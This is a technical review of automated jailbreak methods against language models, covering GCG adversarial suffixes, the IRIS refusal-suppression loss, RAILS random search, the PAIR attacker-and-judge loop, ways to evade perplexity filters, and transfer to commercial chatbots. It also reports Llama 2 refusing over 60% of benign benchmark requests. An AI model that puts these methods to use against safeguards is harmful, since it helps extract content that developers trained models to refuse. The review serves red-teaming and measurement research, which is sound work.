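# From gradient attacks to model-guided loops in automated jailbreaking

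## The parts of an automated jailbreak attack

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers who turn such models into chatbots train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply anyway, and an automated jailbreak attack is a program that searches for jailbreaks. Developers run these attacks on their own models to find weaknesses before release, a practice they call red teaming. Manual red teaming scales poorly. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *HarmBench* that human testers cannot explore the full range of situations a model may meet. Attackers can use the same programs to get answers that a model is trained to refuse.

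### Tokens, refusal and access

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) writes this probability as p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ). To produce a reply, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step. If a model gives "four" a probability of 0.9 after "two plus two equals", and then gives a full stop 0.8, the ending "four." has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

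The software can pick the most likely token every time (greedy decoding), in which case the same prompt should always get the same reply. It can also draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so replies vary and a prompt that failed once may work on the next try.

Safety training shifts these probabilities. Developers train the model on human preferences or example conversations until a harmful request is more likely to produce the opening words of a refusal than those of an answer. This does not necessarily remove what the model learned earlier. Zou and colleagues call it a "repair" of models that can already generate harmful content, and an attacker tries to undo that repair for one reply.

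An attacker's method depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama 2 has white-box access to it. With black-box access, the attacker can only send text and read replies, as with most commercial chatbots. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences, also allows a black-box attacker to practise on a substitute model. Some services have returned token probabilities along with the text, which gives the attacker an intermediate level of access. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks that use these probabilities as white-box.

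### Three roles and a loop

Many attacks divide the work among three roles. The target model is the model under attack. The attacker model is a second language model that writes the prompts. The judge decides whether a reply counts as a jailbreak, and it can be another language model, a smaller classifier or a plain list of refusal phrases. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, arranged the three in a loop for their attack PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement):

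1. Generate: the attacker model receives the test request and writes a prompt.
2. Answer: the target model replies to that prompt.
3. Score: the judge examines the reply and returns a verdict, in the simplest case 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for a failure.
4. Revise: after a failure, the prompt, the reply and the score go back to the attacker model, which writes a new prompt.

The loop ends at the first success or when it reaches a set number of rounds.

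A harmless example shows what the fourth step contributes. Suppose the aim is to get a reply containing the word "seven" from a target model that always answers sums in digits. The attacker model sends "three plus four", the target returns "7", and the judge, which checks only for the word, returns 0. The score shows only that the attempt failed, but the reply shows that the target used a digit, so the attacker model can next request the amount as it would be written on a cheque. A program that ignored the reply could keep sending sums indefinitely.

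Designs differ in the inputs they give the judge. In PAIR, the judge receives the rewritten prompt and the reply. Xu and colleagues instead give it the original request and the reply, leaving out the rewritten prompt because its wording may have changed too much for a judge to recognise the intent. If the attacker model drifts towards a milder question, a judge without the original request may accept a good answer to that question as a success.

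The same judge often steers the search and counts its successes, so an attack can overfit to that judge. Mazeika and colleagues found several earlier papers that reported results on the same metric their methods had optimised. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) therefore bars submitted attacks from using its official judge during the search.

### Cycles, steps and turns

A single-cycle attack runs one optimisation on a local model and uses the result without learning from the final target's replies. A multi-cycle attack repeats the loop above. These labels are descriptive, and published classifications group attacks differently. Yi and colleagues sort attacks by access to the model, and Xu and colleagues sort them by main mechanism. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts PAIR in the same "feedback-based" group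 as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the gradient attack of Zou and colleagues, because both change the prompt in response to a signal.

A single standard GCG run takes 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each, so it evaluates 256,000 inputs. The signal at each step is a number computed from the local model's probabilities, and no model takes a reply as input. PAIR, by contrast, usually runs 30 parallel streams of at most three rounds each.

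Step counts are a poor way to compare attacks, because a step differs from one method to another. When Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, they allowed 50 prompt modifications per question for methods that use an auxiliary model to rewrite the prompt, and they gave GCG 500 of its own steps.

Cycles are also different from conversation turns. Suppose a program is used to get a four-line poem about a lighthouse from a model. It sends a request, gets six lines, and sends a better-worded request in a new conversation. That is two cycles of one turn each. PAIR also uses a new conversation for each attempt, so the target model has no memory of earlier attempts and only the attacker's side keeps a record.

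In a multi-turn attack, the program spreads one attempt over several turns of the same conversation. For example, it might first ask for words that rhyme with "light" and then ask for a four-line poem that uses them. The first exchange is still part of the target model's input when it writes the poem. A program can also combine multi-turn attacks with repeated cycles by scoring a whole conversation and then starting another with a revised plan. Xu and colleagues use "round" to mean a conversation turn, but other papers use it to mean a cycle.

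### Success, queries and transfer

The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the judge records a jailbreak, so 34 successes on 100 requests give a rate of 34%. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found this measure in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers it reviewed. The rate depends on the judge and on much else, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons involve success rates that measure different things.

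An attack's success rate depends partly on how often the model complies with no attack at all. Zou and colleagues sent 388 harmful requests to GPT-4 unaltered and recorded success on 8%. Chu and colleagues recorded 38% for GPT-4 on their own 160 questions. Different judging may explain some of the gap, but Chu and colleagues also asked about subjects such as political activities and impersonation, where the eight models they tested complied with more than 80% of the plain requests.

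An attack's chance of success also depends on the number of tries. Resampling means trying again with fresh randomness, without using information from earlier replies. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attack that revises its prompts over 20 tries must succeed more often than that to show that the revisions help.

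Papers state a query budget, the maximum number of messages an attack may send to the target model for one request. PAIR runs 30 streams of three rounds each, which gives it a budget of 90 queries, and it uses fewer when it succeeds early. The budget excludes calls to the attacker model and the judge. It may also exclude work done in advance. In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues report no query figures for transferred or hand-written prompts because it is unclear how to count the queries.

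A prompt transfers when an attacker finds it on one model and it also works on another. Transfer lets a single-cycle attack on a local model threaten a commercial one, but the success rate varies between models. Chu and colleagues tested prompts that a random-search attack had found on the open model Vicuna, where it succeeded on every question. The prompts worked on 99% of questions for GPT-3.5 and 21% for Llama 2.

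### The standard request sets

Most of the experiments draw their test requests from three public collections.

| Set | Harmful requests | Other contents |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (Zou and colleagues) | 500 behaviours, written as instructions | 500 harmful strings that the model must reproduce exactly |
| HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues) | 510 behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images | an official split into 100 for development and 410 for testing |
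| JailbreakBench (Chao and colleagues) | 100 behaviours in ten categories | 100 benign requests on matching topics |

AdvBench is the oldest of these benchmarks and, in the review by Wan and colleagues, the most reused. They used a version with 520 behaviours. AdvBench is also repetitive. Chu and colleagues counted 24 requests about bombs, so an attack that does well on that topic is credited for it many times. HarmBench added requests with a supporting document or image, partly because a search engine cannot easily answer them.

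The sets overlap. About 18% of JailbreakBench's behaviours come from AdvBench, and another 27% come from HarmBench and a related competition. Many papers use only part of a set. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), for instance, reports results on 50 requests from AdvBench and 80 from HarmBench. With 50 requests, one changed verdict moves the success rate by two percentage points.

JailbreakBench includes benign requests to test whether models refuse too much. Without any added defence, Vicuna declined 9% of them and Llama 2 declined more than 60%. Chao and colleagues concede that some of these requests are borderline, but the gap suggests that Llama 2 resisted attacks partly by declining whole topics.

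### Ancestry before 2023

The gradient attacks developed from work on text classifiers. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a program that sorted news stories by subject. It represented each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the character, and used the gradient to estimate how much every possible swap would raise the classifier's error. One forward and one backward pass through the model gave estimates for all the swaps, whereas the naive method needs a separate run for each. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" made the classifier move a story about Soweto's centenary from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

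*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same estimate for a benign purpose, finding extra words that make a language model perform a task. Its search used gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, ran the model on each, and kept the best. Although the added words made no sense as English, they let the model RoBERTa distinguish positive from negative film reviews with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a prompt written by hand.

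The loop with a judge has a different origin. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write half a million questions, put them to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and ran a classifier over the answers. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. This version had no revision step, but others fed results back by showing the question-writing model earlier questions that had worked or by training it with reinforcement learning. After the most aggressive training, the model drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but it kept repeating one trick, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Perez and colleagues were looking for any question that produced a bad reply, whereas a jailbreak attack starts from a fixed request that the model should refuse.

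Users wrote jailbreaks by hand and shared them online. The best known was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, for ChatGPT. The popular ones that Chu and colleagues tested were long, averaging 677 tokens, compared with 15 for the question alone. These jailbreaks could also stop working without notice. For one widely shared template, Chu and colleagues measured 99% success on GPT-3.5, while Chao and colleagues, in JailbreakBench, measured 0% on a version from November 2023 and suspected that OpenAI had patched the model against it. The two teams used different requests and judges, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

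In July 2023, Zou and colleagues combined two of these lines of work in GCG. They adapted AutoPrompt's search procedure and took the goal of making the model begin its reply with a phrase of agreement from hand-written jailbreaks.

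## Gradient search on local models

In a GCG attack, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and appends a string of tokens called an adversarial suffix. A program uses a local model's weights to improve the suffix one token at a time.

### The affirmative opening

Zou and colleagues' search tries to increase the probability that the model's reply begins by agreeing and restating the request, with "Sure, here is" followed by the topic. They expected a model that had started this way to continue with the answer. They chose this opening over one complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and an answer to one request would not work as a target for another.

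The restatement keeps the reply on topic. If the goal were only the word "Sure", the search could succeed with a suffix that withdraws the request and asks for a joke.

The program minimises a quantity called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L(x) = −log p(target opening | x)

Here x is the whole input, including the suffix. The loss is 0 when the opening has probability 1, and it rises as the opening becomes less likely. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.72 gives a loss of 0.33, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61.

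### One step of the search

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token swaps. Running the model on all of them at every step would take too long. GCG narrows them down in five stages:

1. Gradient: as in HotFlip, the program uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the tokens' rows of zeros and ones to estimate the effect of every possible swap.
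2. Shortlist: at each position, it keeps the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates.
3. Sample: it draws a random batch of 512 swaps from the shortlists, each changing one token.
4. Check: it runs the model on all 512 altered suffixes and computes the exact loss of each.
5. Swap: it adopts the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again.

The shortlists hold 5,120 swaps in total, so each batch covers a tenth of them.

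In a toy example of one step, the request is "What is the capital of France?", the target opening is "Ahoy there", and the suffix has two positions that can hold only the tokens "tree", "ship", "sailor", "please" and "blue". The search starts from "tree tree", which gives the opening a probability of 1% and a loss of 4.61. The gradient ranks "ship" and "sailor" highest at both positions, so shortlisting two tokens per position gives four possible swaps. The program draws three of them and checks each one.

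| Suffix | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact probability of "Ahoy there" | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| sailor tree | 3.0 | 3% | 3.51 |
| tree ship | 2.7 | 0.8% | 4.83 |
| tree sailor | 3.4 | 5% | 3.00 |

The program adopts "tree sailor", and the next step begins from there.

In this example, the swap with the best estimate, "tree ship", makes the loss worse than it was at the start. The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a tiny change in the current token, but a swap replaces the token completely, and the loss may respond differently to such a large change. GCG therefore keeps AutoPrompt's exact check. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction of it that takes less compute, but also keeps the exact check.

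### Results on open models

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, giving both 20-token suffixes, 500 steps and the same batch size. The search methods differ only in that AutoPrompt picks one position at each step and tests replacements there, while GCG tests replacements across the whole suffix. The success rates below are percentages.

| Test | Vicuna 7B: GCG | Vicuna 7B: AutoPrompt | Llama 2 7B: GCG | Llama 2 7B: AutoPrompt |
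|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an exact harmful string | 88 | 25 | 57 | 3 |
| Comply with a request, using a suffix made for it | 99 | 95 | 56 | 45 |
| Comply with 100 new requests, using one shared suffix | 98 | 98 | 84 | 35 |

PEZ and GBDA, which optimise continuous stand-ins for the tokens, produced none of the exact strings. GCG outperforms AutoPrompt by a wide margin on exact strings and on Llama 2, but only slightly at making Vicuna comply, because almost any competent search can do that.

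To find the shared suffix, the program adds up the losses for several training requests. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones, which Zou and colleagues found more effective than starting with all 25. The sum can also include losses from several models. These models must share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, because otherwise their gradients refer to different vocabularies and cannot be added.

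On Llama 2, the shared suffix worked on 84% of requests that weren't used to create it, while suffixes made for individual requests worked on 56%. This is surprising, since it is easier to find a suffix that works on one request than one that works on many.

Later measurements of GCG's success rate on the same Llama 2 model vary widely. Chao and colleagues recorded 2% when they compared it with their own attack, PAIR. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports 34%, and *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports about 45%. All three papers optimised a separate suffix for each request, but they used different requests and judges, so a single figure for GCG on Llama 2 is hard to interpret without its set-up.

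Newer open models have mostly been harder targets. Huang and colleagues measured a 2% success rate on Llama 3. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that success falls as models grow, from 93.3% on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 68.7% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The two models come from different developers, so size may not be the only cause. In the same experiments, attacks succeeded more often on requests about code than on the other harmful requests.

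### Transfer to commercial models

Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on Vicuna 7B and 13B, and a third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They made a fourth by joining the three. They then sent 388 new requests with these suffixes to commercial models.

The better of the two Vicuna suffixes worked on 34.3% of requests for GPT-3.5 and 34.5% for GPT-4. The higher figures that people usually quote count a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. On that basis, the paper's text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5, 53.6% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2, but its results table gives 86.6% and 46.9% for the two OpenAI models. The same method reached 66% on Google's PaLM 2, where Zou and colleagues also sampled eight replies per prompt and counted a success if any of them worked.

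They suspected that the suffixes transferred well to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Attacks on image classifiers also transfer better between a model and another trained to imitate it than between unrelated models. Transfer improved during the first half of an optimisation run and then declined, which suggests that the later steps fitted the suffix to quirks of the local models.

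Chao and colleagues tested GCG transfer for the PAIR paper and found success rates of 57% on GPT-3.5 but only 4% on GPT-4. The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Zou and colleagues | Chao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Local models | Vicuna 7B and 13B, with Guanaco added for one suffix | Vicuna 13B |
| Suffixes | shared across requests, up to four tries | one made for each request, one try |
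| Requests | 388 from AdvBench | JailbreakBench |
| GPT-4 version | March 2023 | January 2024 |
| Judge | refusal phrases, with some human judgement | Llama Guard, a safety classifier |
| GPT-4 result | 46.9% or 53.6% | 4% |

The number of tries explains only part of the gap, since one suffix reached 34.5% in the first experiment. The judges also differ. On 100 human-labelled replies, Chao and colleagues found that the refusal-phrase rule counted 23% of the failures as jailbreaks and that Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks. If Llama Guard missed the same share of jailbreaks among the GPT-4 replies, the true rate would still be only about 8%.

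The change of GPT-4 version is a more likely cause. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack before publishing it and expected their printed examples to stop working. Another replication supports this explanation. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) optimised new suffixes on the original combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco and scored them with the original refusal phrases. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also warn that commercial results are hard to interpret, because a company can patch a model or add filters without telling anyone.

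Their main experiment avoids that problem by using 13 open models. It measures how much a suffix raises the success rate over the plain request, with Llama Guard as judge. On average, suffixes from the original model combinations had no effect on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B or one version of Starling 7B, all of which developers had trained on comparisons between better and worse replies. Suffixes did not even transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, and those optimised directly on the 13B version raised its success rate by only four points.

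Models that learned to refuse only by imitating example replies were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues trained one such model on 2,000 safety examples. It gave harmful replies to 2% of plain requests, close to Starling's 1%, but GCG broke it within the first few steps. A model that rarely gives harmful replies to plain requests may therefore still be vulnerable to an optimised suffix.

Meade and colleagues conclude that most GCG runs fail to find a suffix that transfers widely, though they do not rule out that such suffixes exist. Huang and colleagues reached a compatible result by making one suffix for each of 50 requests and testing every suffix on all 50. Fewer than a tenth of the suffixes worked widely, but those few were strong. On Llama 2, 34% of the suffixes succeeded on the request they were made for, while the best single suffix succeeded on 88% of the 50 requests. Huang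 and colleagues used the same requests to choose the best suffix and to score it, so the 88% somewhat overstates how well it would work on new requests.

Even the average suffix did better across all 50 requests than on the one it was optimized for. Zou and colleagues had seen the same pattern with their shared suffix on Llama 2. If GCG found the best possible suffix for each request, a shared suffix could never beat the individual ones. Huang and colleagues suggest three causes: results vary widely between runs, some requests produce better suffixes than others, and the affirmative opening may be a poor objective.

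*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes a larger test of 1,200 suffixes, each targeting one request. Most also worked on other requests, but the threshold for this was only 2% of 741 instructions. The suffixes varied widely in strength.

### When the opening is not followed by an answer

GCG optimises only for the likelihood of a target opening, so a model can begin "Sure, here is" and then refuse or write about something else. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) optimised a shared suffix over 25 harmful requests on two Qwen2.5 models, which agreed to help and then wrote about Marvel characters or fitness. Their replies to the training requests averaged 0.05 and 0.03 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while Llama 3.1 averaged 0.29 in the same test.

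A judge that only looks for refusal phrases would count any reply without one as a jailbreak, even an off-topic reply about fitness. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found much higher success rates with this method than with GPT-4o as the judge. Phrase matching failed on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, because the reasoning rarely contained the expected refusal phrases.

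The objective still led to many replies on Vicuna and Llama 2 that stricter judges also accepted. But the loss does not always track the real aim, and the program cannot detect the mismatch while it runs. Researchers have responded by adding a better signal to the loss or by checking replies after the search.

### Suppressing refusal inside the model

Huang and colleagues took the first approach. Their method, IRIS, builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that much of a model's tendency to refuse depends on one direction in its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The model usually refuses inputs whose activations point strongly in that direction.

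IRIS adds this measurement to the loss:

L(x) = −(1 − β) log p(target reply | x) + β Σ (r · h)²

Here r is the refusal direction, h is the set of activations at one point in the model, and the sum covers many such points. The dot product r · h measures how far the activations lie along the refusal direction. If r is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), for example, the dot product is 3 and the penalty is 9. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

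IRIS also changes the target text. It removes the refusal direction from the local model's activations, records what the model then writes, and uses that as the target instead of a stock opening. The target is therefore a reply that this model would plausibly give.

On Llama 3, the success rate rose from 2% for plain GCG to 58%. Adding the refusal term while keeping the stock opening already gave about 50%, so most of the gain came from that term. The suffixes also transferred better to other models. Huang and colleagues chose the suffix that worked best on 50 training requests and tested it on commercial models with 50 other requests, sending one message per request. Plain GCG succeeded on 20% of requests for GPT-3.5, 0% for GPT-4 and 2% for GPT-4o, while GCG with the IRIS loss reached 86%, 30% and 22%.

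The paper's headline figure of 76% on GPT-4o comes from combining IRIS with AutoDAN, an attack that evolves hand-written jailbreak prompts by recombining and changing them. AutoDAN alone reached 56%, so the IRIS loss added 20 points to both attacks, and much of the 76% came from the hand-written prompts. The result also depends on the requests and the judge, since the same suffix reached 56% on HarmBench.

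The first version of the work, the 2024 workshop paper *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reported similar results without AutoDAN: over 56% on Llama 3, 36% on GPT-4 and 22% on GPT-4o.

Refusal directions may also explain why only some suffixes transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several properties of suffixes and requests. The suffix property most strongly related to transfer was how far the suffix moved the activations away from the refusal direction. For some models, the request's own alignment with that direction mattered too. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) continues this line of work, using activations to guide the suffix and continuous optimisation to reduce computation.

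All of these methods need white-box access to a local model, so they threaten a commercial one only if the suffix transfers.

### Unnatural text and perplexity filters

GCG does not optimize for readability, and its suffixes usually look like fragments of code and prose in random order. A defender can look for such text by measuring its perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens. For example, if the model gives every token a probability of one in 5,000, the perplexity is 5,000.

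Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that rejected any prompt with a higher perplexity than every plain request in AdvBench. On five open models, it let through at most 1% of prompts with GCG suffixes. Chao and colleagues set their threshold in the same way using JailbreakBench, and GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 56% to 3%. PAIR writes its prompts in ordinary English, and its success rate fell only from 88% to 81% on Vicuna but from 51% to 17% on GPT-3.5, so such a filter can also block readable prompts.

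In both tests the attacker had optimised the prompts without knowing about the filter. Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about it and added perplexity to the GCG loss. The program could lower the perplexity or make the target opening likely, but doing both was difficult. With enough weight on perplexity, nearly all the prompts passed the basic filter, but they succeeded only about as often as the plain requests. A second filter, which checked ten tokens at a time, still caught about 80% of them. Shorter suffixes did better, though the filter still stopped most of those.

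The filter also blocks legitimate prompts. On average, the basic version rejected 6% of ordinary instructions and the ten-token version rejected 9%, but the rates varied widely depending on which model computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter that discards the prompts it flags, and suggested that a service could pass suspicious prompts to other defences instead.

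A more tolerant threshold lets more attacks through. Nurlanov and colleagues used one that would block 5% of real user prompts, and GCG still succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama 2. Newer attacks try to avoid generating the unnatural text that perplexity filters catch. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) describes a search guided by a diffusion language model, which refines many tokens together and so favours coherent wording. In its tests, perplexity filters and classifiers that screen prompts detected this attack's output less often than that of other attacks. The method also needs no direct access to gradients.

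### Search without gradients

GCG needs the model's weights, so it works only on models that the attacker can download. In January 2026, Nurlanov and colleagues published RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), which removes part of this requirement. RAILS changes tokens at random, computes the loss of each altered suffix from the model's output probabilities, and keeps the best suffix. It uses no gradient, so it has no shortlist. The attacker still needs the output probabilities, which services that return only text do not provide.

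The loss has an extra component that makes the program work on the target opening from left to right. In the toy example, suppose the model's most likely first token is "Paris". The standard loss would still fall if a suffix made "there" more likely after "Ahoy", even though the model would not start with "Ahoy". The extra component gives "there" a fixed penalty until "Ahoy" is the most likely first token.

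RAILS also keeps every suffix it has tested. After the search, it selects 100, half for their low loss and half from random points in the run. It collects the source model's replies to these, uses a classifier to find the jailbreaks, and tries up to 20 of the successful suffixes on the target. Including suffixes from different stages helps because those with the lowest loss tend to be near-copies that fail together.

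Nurlanov and colleagues tested these parts on Llama 2, with the same number of model evaluations as GCG.

| Method | Success on Llama 2 |
|---|---|
| GCG | 45% ± 5 |
| RAILS, basic random search | 42% ± 4 |
| RAILS, all parts but only one final try | 78% ± 3 |
| RAILS, all parts and up to 20 tries | 80% ± 2 |

The basic search nearly matched GCG, so the gradient gave little measurable advantage in this test. Removing the new loss from the full system lowered its score by only about three points. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from selecting suffixes by the replies they produced. GCG ran without this selection stage, so the comparison cannot show that random search is better than gradient search when both use it.

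Because RAILS does not combine gradients, it can optimise one suffix on models with different tokenizers. Each model splits the suffix text with its own tokenizer, and RAILS adds the losses. Nurlanov and colleagues report transfer rates for this method of 82.9% on GPT-3.5, 51.2% on Gemini Pro 1.5 and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 53.5%, 12.5% and 19.5% for GCG.

The advantage on GPT-4 Turbo is weaker than it looks. The rates for RAILS are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test set of 41 requests, so the difference between 22.0% and 19.5% is one request. The three figures also come from two different groups of source models. The group used for the GPT-3.5 and Gemini figures reached only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo, while the group that reached 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo reached 61.0% on GPT-3.5. An attacker would not know in advance which group to use. The OpenAI models in the test date from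 November 2023, so the results are weak evidence about the commercial models of 2026.

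## Query experiments with an attacker model and a judge

GCG and RAILS both need more than a model's text replies. In October 2023, Chao and colleagues published PAIR, which needs only the replies and can therefore attack a commercial model directly. PAIR rewrites the whole prompt in ordinary language and uses a judge's verdict on each reply to guide the search, whereas GCG uses gradients to swap tokens in a suffix.

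### The PAIR algorithm

The goal is a condition on the target model's reply:

find P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is the target's reply to P

Unlike GCG's loss, this condition applies to the finished reply, so a reply that agrees and then changes the subject should fail. But a verdict carries much less information than a loss. GCG gets an exact number for each of its 512 candidates, while a flat refusal and a nearly complete answer can both get a verdict of 0. In the first version of PAIR, GPT-4 provided more detail by scoring each reply from 1 to 10, though only a 10 counted as a jailbreak. The attacker model also reads the reply along with its score.

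A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, gives the attacker model its role, the test request and some worked examples. In each round, the attacker model writes an assessment of the last attempt and how to improve on it, then writes the next prompt. Only the prompt goes to the target.

The program sends each prompt in a new conversation, so an early refusal does not affect the target's later answers. If the record of attempts grows too long for the attacker model's context window, the program drops the oldest rounds.

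The number of parallel streams, N, is the breadth of the search, and the maximum number of rounds in each, K, is its depth. The query budget is N × K. The streams do not share their histories, and the attack ends when any of them succeeds. A budget of 60 queries would allow 60 streams of one round, which only resamples from the attacker model, or one stream of 60 rounds, which relies entirely on refinement. Chao and colleagues chose 20 streams of three rounds, and later 30.

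### Success rates in two versions

The first version of "Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" used Vicuna as the attacker model, GPT-4 as the judge and 50 requests from AdvBench. A July 2024 revision used the open model Mixtral as the attacker, Llama Guard as the judge and the 100 requests of JailbreakBench.

| Target | First version (N=20, K=3) | Revision (N=30, K=3) |
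|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 88% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 48% |
| Google | 72% (PaLM 2) | 73% (Gemini Pro) |
| Anthropic | 6% (Claude 2) | 0% (Claude 2.1) |

Most of the revised rates are lower, even though the budget rose from 60 queries to 90. Too much changed between the versions to identify one cause, but Llama Guard tends to miss jailbreaks, which would lower the later figures. All of these targets are now several generations old, so the table is mainly of historical interest.

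PAIR succeeded far more often on GPT-4 than on Llama 2, a smaller model that anyone can download. In the first version of the paper, GCG had a 54% success rate on Llama 2, compared with 10% for PAIR. Chao and colleagues attributed the difference to Llama 2's extensive safety training against readable attacks. GCG's advantage disappeared in the revised version, where its success rate on Llama 2 was only 2%.

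The "twenty queries" in the paper's title refers only to successful attacks. In the first version, successful attacks on GPT-4 took 16.6 queries on average, while failed ones used all 60. With a 62% success rate, the average across all requests is 0.62 × 16.6 + 0.38 × 60, or about 33 queries. That is still far fewer than GCG's 256,000 evaluations, but GCG runs those on the attacker's own copy of a model, while every PAIR query goes through the target's provider, who can log it.

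### The choice of attacker model

A more capable attacker model did not always do better. Against PaLM 2, Vicuna reached 72% and GPT-3.5 58%, although GPT-3.5 scores higher on standard benchmarks. In the revision, with Vicuna as the target, Mixtral reached 88% and GPT-3.5 69%. Chao and colleagues offer three explanations: GPT-3.5's safeguards may keep it from writing manipulative prompts, Vicuna may follow the system prompt more closely, and a program can control an open model's output format directly. They ruled out Llama 2 as an attacker because it often refused even harmless requests.

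The safeguards are probably a large part of the answer. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) trained 22 open models further to remove their refusals, then ran four attacks, including PAIR, on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. With the refusals gone, an attacker model's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was strongest for the test's social-science questions. This fits an attack that works by persuasion, but it is weak evidence about which skill matters because strong models score well on nearly everything.

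The target's capability matters too. Panfilov and colleagues measure the gap between an attacker's score a and a target's score t as

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

and fit a line for each target. The median line is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 δ − 0.79

If both models score 50%, the gap is 0 and the predicted success rate is 31%. If the target scores 80% instead, the gap is −1.39 and the predicted rate falls to 4%. If the attacker scores 80% and the target 50%, the predicted rate is 83%. These predictions are for the best of the four attacks, and a request counts as a success if any of up to 25 tries worked. The median line leaves out the Llama 2 models and an early Llama 3, which resisted attack much better than expected from their scores.

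In the first version of the paper, Chao and colleagues also tested the attacker's instructions, using Vicuna against PaLM 2. Removing the worked examples lowered success only from 72% to 70%, but the average number of queries rose from 14.6 to 21.3, and the prompts became more direct and less inventive. Removing the written self-assessment lowered success from 72% to 56%, or eight fewer successes on 50 requests. The assessment therefore seems to help, but a single run cannot show by how much.

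### How much of the success came from refinement

The self-assessment result suggests that reasoning about earlier attempts is useful. In the depth experiment, however, Chao and colleagues ran streams of up to eight rounds on 30 requests to GPT-3.5 and found that jailbreaks were most likely on the first or second query, and that each further round added less. Beyond 50 rounds the results got worse, possibly because the attacker model started repeating itself.

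PAIR's 88% success rate on Vicuna is not, by itself, evidence that refinement works, because the first prompts alone could produce a high success rate. The first prompt in a stream cannot use feedback, since there is no reply yet, and with 30 streams PAIR can send 30 such prompts. If each had an independent 6.8% chance of working, at least one would work on 88% of requests. This calculation does not estimate PAIR's actual first-round success, because real requests vary in difficulty and the prompts are not independent.

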